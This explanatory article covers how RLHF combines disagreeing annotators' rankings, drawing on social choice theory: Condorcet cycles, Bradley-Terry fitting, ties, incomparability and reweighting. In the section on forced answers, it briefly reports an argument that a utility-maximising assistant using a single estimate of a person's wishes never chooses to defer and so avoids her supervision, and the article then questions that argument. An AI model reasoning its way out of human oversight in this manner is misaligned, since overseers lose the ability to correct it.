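# Aggregating ordinal human preferences for AI systems: what a defensible aggregation rule must satisfy

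## Rankings, aggregation rules and how they enter AI training

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning several people's rankings of the same options into one collective result. It arises in elections, in committees that award prizes, and in the training of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on judgments about which of several outputs is better, made by people who disagree. Any procedure that combines the judgments is an aggregation rule, a function that takes in everyone's rankings and returns the collective result.

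Social choice theory studies such rules. In eighteenth-century France, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting methods. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951 by asking which conditions any method could satisfy together (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that AI developers could avoid naive mistakes by drawing on this field.

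The people who supply the comparisons are called annotators, and the outputs they compare are called responses. Social choice theorists call the annotators "voters" and the responses "alternatives" or "candidates". A written principle can also take the annotator's place. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a second language model uses them to compare responses. This leaves open what to do when two principles favour different responses.

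### Ordinal preferences and profiles

An ordinal preference records only the order of the options. A person may rank A above B because she finds A slightly clearer or because she finds B disgusting, and her ranking is the same in both cases.

An annotator's preferences form a weak order, meaning a ranking that allows ties (such as "A first, B and C tied for second"), if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two responses, the annotator places one at least as high as the other. An annotator who refuses to compare a poem with a proof has incomplete preferences, whereas calling them "equally good" counts as a comparison. Preferences are transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A violates transitivity. A profile is the list of all annotators' rankings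 of the same responses, for example "Ann: A > B; Ben: B > A".

Two small profiles are enough to show most of what can go wrong. In the five-annotator profile, three annotators rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A. In the cyclic profile there are three annotators and four responses: one ranks P > Q > R > S, another Q > R > S > P, and the last R > S > P > Q. Counting heads on each pair gives these results:

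| Profile | Pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-annotator | A against B | A wins 3–2 |
| Five-annotator | A against C | A wins 3–2 |
| Five-annotator | B against C | B wins 5–0 |
| Cyclic | P against Q | P wins 2–1 |
| Cyclic | Q against R | Q wins 2–1 |
| Cyclic | R against P | R wins 2–1 |
| Cyclic | S against P | S wins 2–1 |
| Cyclic | Q against S | Q wins 2–1 |
| Cyclic | R against S | R wins 3–0 |

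In the five-annotator profile, the majority relation (X stands above Y when more than half prefer X to Y) is a ranking, A > B > C. Response A beats every rival, which makes it the Condorcet winner, even though two of the five annotators put it last. The cyclic profile has no Condorcet winner because P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, although each of the three annotators has transitive preferences. Condorcet published this discovery in 1785, and it is why a group's preferences need to be checked for cycles even when no member's preferences contain one.

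### What a rule may return

Aggregation rules differ in what they return. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, distinguishes social welfare functions, which return a full collective ranking, from social choice functions, which return one winning response. AI training adds the reward function, which assigns a number to each response. A rule can also return a lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses. Lotteries are a natural fit for language models, which already pick their words at random from a distribution, though they look odd in an election. A model's policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt, so it defines a lottery for every prompt.

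A criterion written for one kind of output may have no obvious meaning for another. Pareto efficiency, for example, requires that the collective result not favour Y over X if every annotator prefers X to Y. All five annotators prefer B to C, so a ranking must not place C above B, a single winner must not be C, and a reward function must score B at least as high as C. The condition is ambiguous for a policy. It could require that C never appear, that C appear less often than B, or only that training raise B's probability by a larger factor than C's.

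By contrast, every reward function is automatically transitive because numbers are ordered, so a reward fitted to the cyclic profile must reverse at least one preference in the cycle or turn it into a tie. Conitzer and colleagues point out that Arrow's theorem, which shows that certain attractive conditions on rankings cannot all hold at once, needs a separate version for rules that pick a single winner.

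### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text and has usually had some further training on good examples. Annotators compare its responses, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

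*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses from best to worst, with between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. When the developers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Although the contractors provided rankings, the reward model learned from pairs, with no record of who had ranked them.

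The fitting step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how rewards produce choices. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that about 73% choose the better response, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Fitting consists of choosing the reward function under which the comparisons in the data are most probable. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other. The developers minimise

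L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison that the reward function gets right by a wide margin adds almost nothing to this loss, while one that it gets wrong adds roughly the size of the gap. Only differences in reward enter, so adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

In the last step the developers look for a policy π with high expected reward that also stays close to the base model. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, they maximise

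E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen only the kind of response that annotators compared, and its scores become unreliable far from those. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

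To see why, call the right-hand side, scaled so that it sums to one, π*. A line of algebra turns the objective into a constant minus (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. Real training only approximates this optimum. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger tilt towards high reward. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty and write exp(r/β), so it is worth checking which convention is in force before comparing numbers.)

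Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this formula to write the reward as (1/β) · log(π / π_base) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Fitting one reward to people who disagree

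Suppose that everyone in the five-annotator profile judges every pair. Three of the five prefer A to B, and three of the five prefer A to C. Under Bradley-Terry, each result implies a reward gap of about 0.41, so B and C should have equal rewards and annotators should split evenly between them. But all five prefer B to C, so no reward function fits all three results.

The loss still has a minimum. With A's reward set to 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24. The fitted model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do. The fitted ranking is B > A > C, which agrees with the Borda count, a classical voting rule. No annotator gave this ranking, since the majority ranked A > B > C and the minority ranked B > C > A.

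Policy training then enlarges the gap. If the base model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, the trained model gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. At β = 10, B's share is above 95%. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small aggregation error in the reward can move a great deal of probability once optimisation is strong. The result also depends on the base model. If it gave C ten times as often as B, the trained model at β = 1 would still give C about twice as often as B, although B has the higher reward and every annotator prefers B to C. So a reward function can satisfy Pareto efficiency while the policy trained on it does not, on at least one natural reading of the condition.

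Reward fitting can be called aggregation because it trades off some people's preferences against others'. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the annotator's identity as "hidden context" because it affects the comparison but is never an input to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. This trade-off results from the fitting procedure, without anyone at the company having chosen it.

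On the opposing reading, there is one true reward, disagreement is noise around it, and the fit is an estimate of it. Much of RLHF's mathematics assumes this, and the assumption is reasonable. Condorcet's jury theorem supports it by showing that if jurors are each independently right with the same probability, better than chance, a majority is right more often than any one juror, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Annotators also get tired and misread things. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement has little to do with conflicting values.

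According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the estimation reading holds when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that records those views without distortion. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one response is clearly better. Value-laden tasks meet them less often. An answer on such a task may reflect neither a mistake nor a conviction, because people also answer questions on which they have no view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

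Data from a single pair cannot show whether annotators disagree with one another or each waver between the options. A share of about 60% for A could come from 300 people who firmly prefer A and 200 who firmly prefer B, or from 500 people who each choose A three times in five. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases. Looking at several pairs together also separates them to some extent. With 500 annotators in the proportions of the five-annotator profile, no single reward with Bradley-Terry noise could plausibly produce the three results.

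With very few annotators, one person's mistake can change the result. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post. Similarly, if the first annotator in the cyclic profile meant to rank Q above P and slipped, the correct profile has no cycle, and Q beats every alternative. InstructGPT's developers could rarely have checked for a split or a cycle, because most comparisons had only one annotator to save money.

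Part of the question depends on what the annotators are there to do, which is not an empirical matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, so designers can overrule them freely and treat disagreement as statistical noise. They may supply evidence, either about a fact, where Condorcet's reasoning applies, or about what a community thinks, where the split in opinion is what should be measured. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public, in which case the choice of how to combine their votes is a question of fairness and legitimacy that more data cannot answer. Coyne recommends breaking the annotation task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each.

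Even where the estimation reading is correct, a developer who fits one reward to many people's comparisons is still using an aggregation rule. The fit is a function from profiles to rewards, whatever the developer intended, so anyone can ask which criteria it meets. If the comparisons reflect one truth with well-behaved noise around it, that is a good argument for the Bradley-Terry fit, but otherwise the fit needs some other defence.

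## Collecting the rankings: whose, over what, and what to do with incomplete answers

Before anyone applies an aggregation rule, the developers decide who ranks, which responses the rankers see and which answers the form allows. Each decision can change the outcome.

### Who ranks, and how much each person counts

Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system affects, including small children and animals, who would need someone to speak for them. Developers can't ask all of them, so they need a smaller group, which they have often recruited through online piecework platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which choose members to match the population, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

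If a sample does not match the population, the usual fix is to reweight it. Suppose that in the five-annotator profile, the three people who rank A > B > C come from a group that makes up 40% of the population, and the two who rank B > C > A come from the other 60%. To match those shares, each of the three counts as 2/3 of a person and each of the two as 3/2. The first group's total weight falls from 3 to 2 and the second's rises from 2 to 3, so A's 3–2 wins over B and C become 3–2 losses. The majority ranking changes from A > B > C to B > C > A, even though no annotator's ranking has changed.

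Some results depend less on the weights. B stays above C under any weights because every annotator prefers B to C. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B > A > C both before and after the reweighting because it gives the same order as the Borda score (the share of annotators who prefer a response to a competitor, averaged over competitors). B has the highest Borda score as long as the second group holds more than a third of the weight. A developer who is unsure of the right weights can therefore try several and see which conclusions hold.

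Unequal weights break anonymity, the condition that the result stays the same when two annotators swap their ballots. Conitzer and colleagues think this may sometimes be acceptable, for instance if some evaluators are more experienced or have been influenced by others. Extra weight for experience makes sense when annotators supply evidence about a fact, but it is much harder to justify when they represent the public.

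### Principles as voters

Developers can also treat principles as the voters. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked annotators to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each such principle as a voter with its own ranking. These rankings can form a cycle, just as people's can. If the rankings for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are the three in the cyclic profile, no response beats all the others.

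Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a few principles agree unanimously more often than many people do. If each voter independently prefers one response with probability 0.8, three voters are unanimous about half the time and forty almost never. A condition such as Pareto efficiency, which applies only when everyone agrees, therefore applies more often when the voters are a few principles than when they are many people.

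Weights are also harder to set for principles, because "one person, one vote" has no obvious counterpart. A developer who splits harmlessness into "not toxic" and "not dangerous" raises its share from one vote in three to two in four. Somebody also still has to judge which response is more honest, and people disagree about that too. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a mixed design in which annotators justify their rankings by principles from a fixed menu. The system then learns to rate responses on each principle and, separately, how to combine the ratings.

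### Which responses

Annotators usually see a handful of responses to each prompt, and which responses they see can change the aggregate ranking. In the five-annotator profile, three of five prefer A to B, so a Bradley-Terry fit to those two responses alone would rank A above B. When C is included, the fit ranks B first.

Developers also filter the pairs after collecting them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta discarded pairs with similar responses for Llama 3. The developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a training pair. Such filtering gives cleaner data, but in Qwen2's case an earlier reward model determines what the later policy learns from.

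### Four reasons for not choosing

Most comparison forms require the annotator to pick a winner. Suppose a user has asked for feedback on a business plan and an annotator has no preference on record between two responses. That could mean several things:

| Situation | What would settle it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference: she finds them equally good | A slight improvement to either one, if she can notice it | As a tie |
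| Incomparability: one is more accurate, the other kinder | A decision about how to trade accuracy against kindness | As a conflict between criteria |
| Lack of knowledge: the plan turns on tax law she does not know | Information | As no evidence, or a question for someone who knows |
| A pair never shown | Asking her | As missing data |

The difference matters even in a simple count. If one of the three A-first annotators in the five-annotator profile has no recorded preference between A and B, the score is 2–2. That is a tie if she is indifferent, but if nobody showed her the pair, asking her would make it 3–2 for A. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, distinguish preferences that have gaps from complete preferences that nobody has fully collected. In the second case, social choice theorists usually look for "possible winners", the alternatives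 that would win under at least one way of filling in the missing answers.

### How forced answers make a consistent person look random

Suppose an annotator cares about accuracy and kindness, and ranks two responses only if one scores higher on both. She gives response F, which is frank, 6 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, and response G, which is gentle, 3 and 8. Response F+, which is F with an error corrected and a friendlier opening, gets 7 and 3. She prefers F+ to F but cannot rank G against either. She is not indifferent between F and G, because if she were, she should prefer F+ to G.

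Now suppose the form requires her to choose. She might take a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight w on accuracy that shifts a little each time. F beats G if w is above 2/3, and F+ beats G if w is above 5/9. If w is 0.7 when she compares F with G and 0.5 when she compares F+ with G, she picks F in the first comparison and G in the second. She still prefers F+ to F, so her answers form a cycle, F > G > F+ > F, although her actual preferences contain none.

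Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what such a person looks like from outside. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the leads of x over y on the two criteria, t the average weight on the first criterion and τ the spread of that weight. Then she picks x with probability of about

Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ · |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

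where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t = 0.65 and τ = 0.1, she picks F over G 43% of the time and F+ over G 83% of the time. She picks F+ over F every time, because the two leads are equal and the shifting weight makes no difference. A Bradley-Terry model that matches her choices against G implies that she would pick F over F+ about 14% of the time, which she never does. Her apparent noise is largest where the criteria conflict, while Bradley-Terry treats it as the same everywhere.

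Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it doesn't let people answer "incomparable". They study a game in which an AI assistant designed to maximise a person's utility can act, do nothing or defer to her. If the assistant relies on a single best estimate of her utility and treats her choices as noisy, deferring is never its best option, since on its own estimate she can only make the outcome worse. Forced comparisons make a rational person's choices look noisy, so they can lead the assistant to avoid her supervision. If she may answer "incomparable", no other option is better on every criterion than deferring.

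The first half of the argument, that forced answers distort the data, holds up well and requires little more than conflicting criteria. The second half, that this distortion leads to lost supervision, also requires the assistant to have no uncertainty about what the person wants. An assistant that kept track of its uncertainty could still have reason to defer to the person.

### Models that allow ties

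A tie button is the simplest change to the form, and statisticians have had models for it since the 1960s. In Rao and Kupper's version of 1967, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold α. If d is the reward of y minus the reward of y′, then

P(y preferred) = σ(d − α),

P(y′ preferred) = σ(−d − α),

and a tie takes the remaining probability. At α = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set α to about 1.10, at which equally good responses tie half the time. With a reward gap of 2, the better response then wins 71% of comparisons, the worse one wins 4%, and 25% are ties. Davidson's version of 1970 uses a different formula for ties but behaves similarly.

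Chen and colleagues put both versions into direct preference optimization and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 candidates per sentence and used the pair with the largest difference in an automatic quality score as a clear preference and the pair with the smallest difference as a tie. Performance fell when they added the ties to ordinary training and labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. The tie-aware versions could use the same pairs without that loss. Because no human declared these ties, the experiment provides little evidence about what people mean when they press a tie button.

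*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that a model that leaves out ties inaccurately estimates how strong preferences are.

 

If 30 people prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 call it a tie, dropping the ties leaves A with 60% and a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 55% and a gap of 0.20.

A tie-aware model uses one threshold for all pairs, so it predicts the same share of ties whenever two rewards are equal, whether everyone is indifferent or half the annotators firmly prefer each response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes these cases, since a shared tie is a form of agreement. A tie-aware model also cannot represent incomparability. If the annotator in the example presses "tie" for G against both F and F+, fitting the model pulls all three rewards together, although she would never choose F over F+.

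### Adding "incomparable" to the form

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let annotators give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each response a separate reward on each criterion. With two criteria, and δ₁ and δ₂ as the first response's leads, the four answers get these scores:

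- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ · |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The parameters α and β set how readily people answer "equivalent" and "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts "incomparable" 79% of the time for F against G and 17% of the time for F+ against F. With a single criterion and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's tie model, and removing ties as well reduces it to Bradley-Terry.

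An "incomparable" label makes fitting harder because it records that the criteria conflict, but not which response is better on which criterion. Two opposite solutions can therefore fit equally well while their average fits badly, and the fitting procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with the behaviour they require has this problem when there are two or more criteria. The developer must also specify the number of criteria in advance. If there are two, the developer cannot tell from the data which is accuracy and which is kindness, and if there are more, the data determine only the total across criteria. Asking annotators to rate accuracy and kindness separately would avoid much of this, but would require more questions.

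### How much a partial ranking should count

If annotators may skip pairs, some will rank more pairs than others. Terzopoulou and Endriss let each annotator submit any set of pairwise preferences that contains no cycle, and give each preference a weight that depends on how many pairs that annotator ranked. The rule returns the ranking that agrees with the largest total weight of preferences. Two notable options are constant weights, which count every comparison as 1, and even weights, which divide a total of 1 equally among each annotator's comparisons.

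Suppose one annotator ranks only A over B, while two others rank B over A and also rank two unrelated pairs each. Constant weights, which count every comparison as one vote, put B ahead by 2 to 1. Even weights, which split one vote equally among an annotator's comparisons, put A ahead by 1 to 2/3, against the majority. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that only constant weights always follow the majority on a pair when nobody has compared either option with anything else.

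With constant weights, however, people can gain influence by agreeing to submit each other's preferences. Suppose Ann ranks only A over B, Ben only D over E, and Carl only B over A. Ann and Carl cancel out. If Ann and Ben agree to each submit both of their preferences, A beats B by 2 to 1 under constant weights, though nobody has learned anything new about A or B. Under even weights, A and B stay tied because Ann's and Ben's votes for A over B each count for half. No weighting of this kind can both follow the majority and be immune to such pacts.

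The standard reward-model loss gives every comparison the same weight, so an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of one who labels 10. That is fine if the labels are interchangeable evidence about quality, but it is an odd way to represent the public, because the fastest annotators get the most influence.

### The case for forced choice

Forced choice keeps the form simple, makes every answer a usable comparison, and prevents annotators from using the tie button to avoid thinking. *GenArena* (2026) provides some evidence of that last problem from an AI judge of generated images. In cases where humans saw a clear winner, the judge declared a tie nearly 40% of the time when it was allowed to, and its accuracy was 54.9%. When it had to choose, its accuracy on these cases rose to 83.9%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on roughly three-quarters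 of the cases it had previously called ties, much better than guessing.

That test covers only pairs with a clear winner, where a tie is always wrong. When there is no right answer, a forced choice can add bias as well as noise. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models questions about preferences that the available information did not settle. Without an "uncertain" option, almost all the uncertain answers became "yes" instead of splitting evenly between "yes" and "no".

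Both results concern models, and people may use a tie button differently. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Ties made up 11.4% of judgments for the median pair of chatbots and 21.1% where the two were closely matched. If visitors pressed "tie" only to save effort, the share of ties would probably depend less on how closely the chatbots were matched.

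Forced choice is easiest to defend when annotators judge a single quality and the differences between responses are small. A slightly better response will win slightly more often, and a tie option would lose that information. Forced choice is hardest to defend when criteria conflict, because the answers depend on a trade-off that the annotator has not made.

Some developers make the trade-off for her. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators had to put correctness first and consider length, fluency or politeness only to break ties. Under that instruction, the annotator with two criteria would pick F over G every time. Her answers would be consistent, but they would reflect the developer's decision to put accuracy ahead of kindness.

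### What to record

The same audit offered four answers: A, B, "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge". The last option still combines two different situations, knowing that both responses are wrong and being unable to judge them. A more informative form would have separate buttons for "equally good", "better in different ways" and "I don't know enough", and the dataset would mark pairs that the annotator never saw. Whether both responses are bad is a separate question, because one bad response can still be better than another.

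Each answer also needs an annotator ID, which can be anonymous. Without it, nobody can reweight groups, limit the influence of prolific annotators or check one person's answers for cycles. The IDs also help explain odd patterns. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, human annotators called 2.0% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs ties on overall quality. The Urdu responses may have been more alike, or the Urdu annotators may have been more willing to call a tie. Researchers need to know who labelled each pair to tell these explanations apart.

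To distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency in one annotator's judgments, several annotators should judge some of the same pairs, and each should judge a few pairs twice. InstructGPT's annotators rarely judged the same pairs as one another.

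## Checking whether the group's preferences are transitive

A Condorcet cycle is a list of three or more responses in which each beats the next by majority and the last beats the first. As the cyclic profile shows, a group can have such a cycle even when none of its members has cyclic preferences.

The group's preferences can form a cycle because a different majority supports each step. In the cyclic profile, the first and third annotators prefer P to Q, the first and second prefer Q to R, and the second and third prefer R to P. Only the first annotator prefers both P to Q and Q to R, so only she must rank P above R, and the other two outvote her.

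### How to find a cycle

If no pair of responses is tied, checking every set of three is enough to tell whether the group's preferences are transitive. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that every Condorcet cycle then contains three responses that form a cycle by themselves. In the cycle P > Q > R > S > P, for example, if R beats P, then P, Q and R form a cycle. If P beats R, removing Q leaves the cycle P > R > S > P. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, one response at a time, until a cycle of three is found.

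Counting wins is faster than checking every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. If response i wins wᵢ of its pairwise contests, the number of three-response cycles among n responses is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

In the cyclic profile, P and S win one contest each and Q and R win two each, so the number of three-option cycles is 4 − 2 = 2: P > Q > R > P and P > Q > S > P.

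This shortcut can miss cycles when some pairs tie. Suppose a fourth annotator joins the cyclic profile and ranks S > P > Q > R. Now P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P, all by 3–1, while P ties with R and Q ties with S. These results form a cycle of four, but every set of three options includes a tied pair, so there is no cycle of three. With an even number of annotators, a developer needs to search for cycles of every length.

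A Condorcet winner can exist even when some responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. A developer who needs only one response can choose the fourth and ignore the cycle, but one who needs a full ranking or a reward function cannot ignore it. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every response then loses to at least one other, so a path that moves from each response to one that beats it must eventually repeat a response, because the list is finite.

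### Why no reward function can match a cycle

Because numbers are ordered, any reward function r must reverse or tie at least one majority preference in a cycle. No method of fitting r avoids this, even with a better loss function or a larger dataset.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, put a number on the conflict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins with probability 2/3 needs a reward lead of log 2, or about 0.69. Three such leads around a cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any reward function,

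(r(P) − r(Q)) + (r(Q) − r(R)) + (r(R) − r(P)) = 0.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three responses alone gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. It would make the same prediction for three responses that annotators could not tell apart.

The converse also holds. Liu and colleagues say that a reward function captures the majority relation if r(X) > r(Y) whenever a majority prefers X to Y. They prove that, without ties, such a function exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. With no cycle there is a Condorcet winner, so one can construct the function by assigning the highest reward to that winner, removing it, and repeating with the responses that remain.

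The theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not that training will find it. In the five-annotator profile, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C match every majority preference, but the Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B first. A developer can check for cycles to learn whether agreement with every majority is possible, but still needs to check the fitted reward separately.

### How often random rankings produce a cycle

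Liu and colleagues calculate how likely cycles are when annotators draw their rankings at random from a Luce model. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks her first choice with probability proportional to weight, then her second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture.

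Suppose that m annotators, at least three, rank n responses independently and that all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds. Then

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the bounds. Under impartial culture, the same constants work for every m. As n grows, the chance of a cycle therefore approaches one exponentially fast. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it concerns a growing number of responses.)

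The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Up to logarithmic factors, it shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance. With five annotators it is n^(−2/3), and with any even number it is 1/n. The chance still goes to zero if one response has a much larger weight than the rest, or if a small enough minority of annotators rank however they like.

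Both results concern very large numbers of responses. Liu and colleagues used between 100 and 400 responses in the simulations they ran to confirm the rate for Condorcet winners. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine, and at that scale the limiting results can be misleading. If a response has ten times the weight of each of its rivals, a panel of three annotators puts any given rival above it with a probability of about 2.3%. Against three rivals, the response is the Condorcet winner at least 93% of the time, whereas against 1,000 it loses to about 23 on average.

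The assumptions also need checking against real annotators. Under impartial culture, two annotators would agree on a pair half the time, but InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. With three responses and three annotators, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% under impartial culture. It drops to about 0.5% under a Luce model whose weights are evenly spaced so that annotators agree 73% of the time on average. The chance rises with more responses or with responses closer in quality.

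Liu and colleagues let n grow because a language model can produce endless responses. But many of these responses would be paraphrases of each other, and an annotator who likes one paraphrase will usually like another. The Luce model does not account for this similarity.

A more serious limitation is that these cycles come from having few annotators. Under the Luce model, the probability that an annotator prefers X to Y is X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. A reward function can therefore represent the preferences of the annotators' population perfectly, and only the small panel has a cycle. If the weights differ and n stays fixed, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training will fail to represent human preferences, but their theorem supports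 this only where the panel's own preferences are what count. This would be true of a citizens' assembly with final authority or a short list of principles, but not of contractors who stand in for a wider public.

A large population can still have a cycle if it contains groups with different values. If a third of the public ranks P > Q > R, a third Q > R > P and a third R > P > Q, surveying more people won't remove the cycle. Liu and colleagues also drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. Because these mixtures were random, the share of real populations with a cycle could be far from 6%.

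### How a reward model's features can hide a cycle

A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and calculates the reward from those numbers. Two different responses with the same features therefore get the same reward, however strongly annotators prefer one of them.

Dong and colleagues use this to split the reward model's error into two parts. For a pair of responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first, p̃ the average of this share over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart from this one, and q the share that the reward function predicts. The excess loss is the amount by which the Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the lowest value that any prediction could achieve. Averaged over pairs,

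excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ q)].

The term with p and p̃ is the embedding loss, which measures the information lost in the features. The term with p̃ and q is the agreement cost, which measures how badly a single reward function fits the information that remains.

In their example, three responses P, Q and R form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. P has features (1, 0), Q has (0, 1) and R has (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish P from R. When P and R are treated as the same, the preferences average to an even split on every pair, which equal rewards fit exactly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. A reward model that uses both features distinguishes all three responses, so the embedding loss falls to zero. But no rewards fit the cycle exactly, so the agreement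 cost rises to about 0.057 and the total stays the same.

Adding features cannot increase the embedding loss, but it can increase the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues tested this on three collections of human judgments: Jester, in which people rate jokes; Sushi, in which they rank types of sushi; and MT-Bench, in which they compare chatbots' answers in multi-turn conversations. They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, computed features of each text with pretrained encoders, and gave items with the same features the same reward. In their charts for all three datasets, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the number of feature dimensions grows. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

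That last finding is not a reason for a developer to use poorer features. A reward model can always be fitted without using the extra features, so adding them cannot worsen its best achievable total. If the total rises when they are added, the cause must be something other than the cycle, such as a fit that stopped short of the optimum. In the experiments with direct preference optimization, for instance, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, without refitting it for each set of features. Even when coarser features lower the agreement cost, the annotators disagree as much as before.

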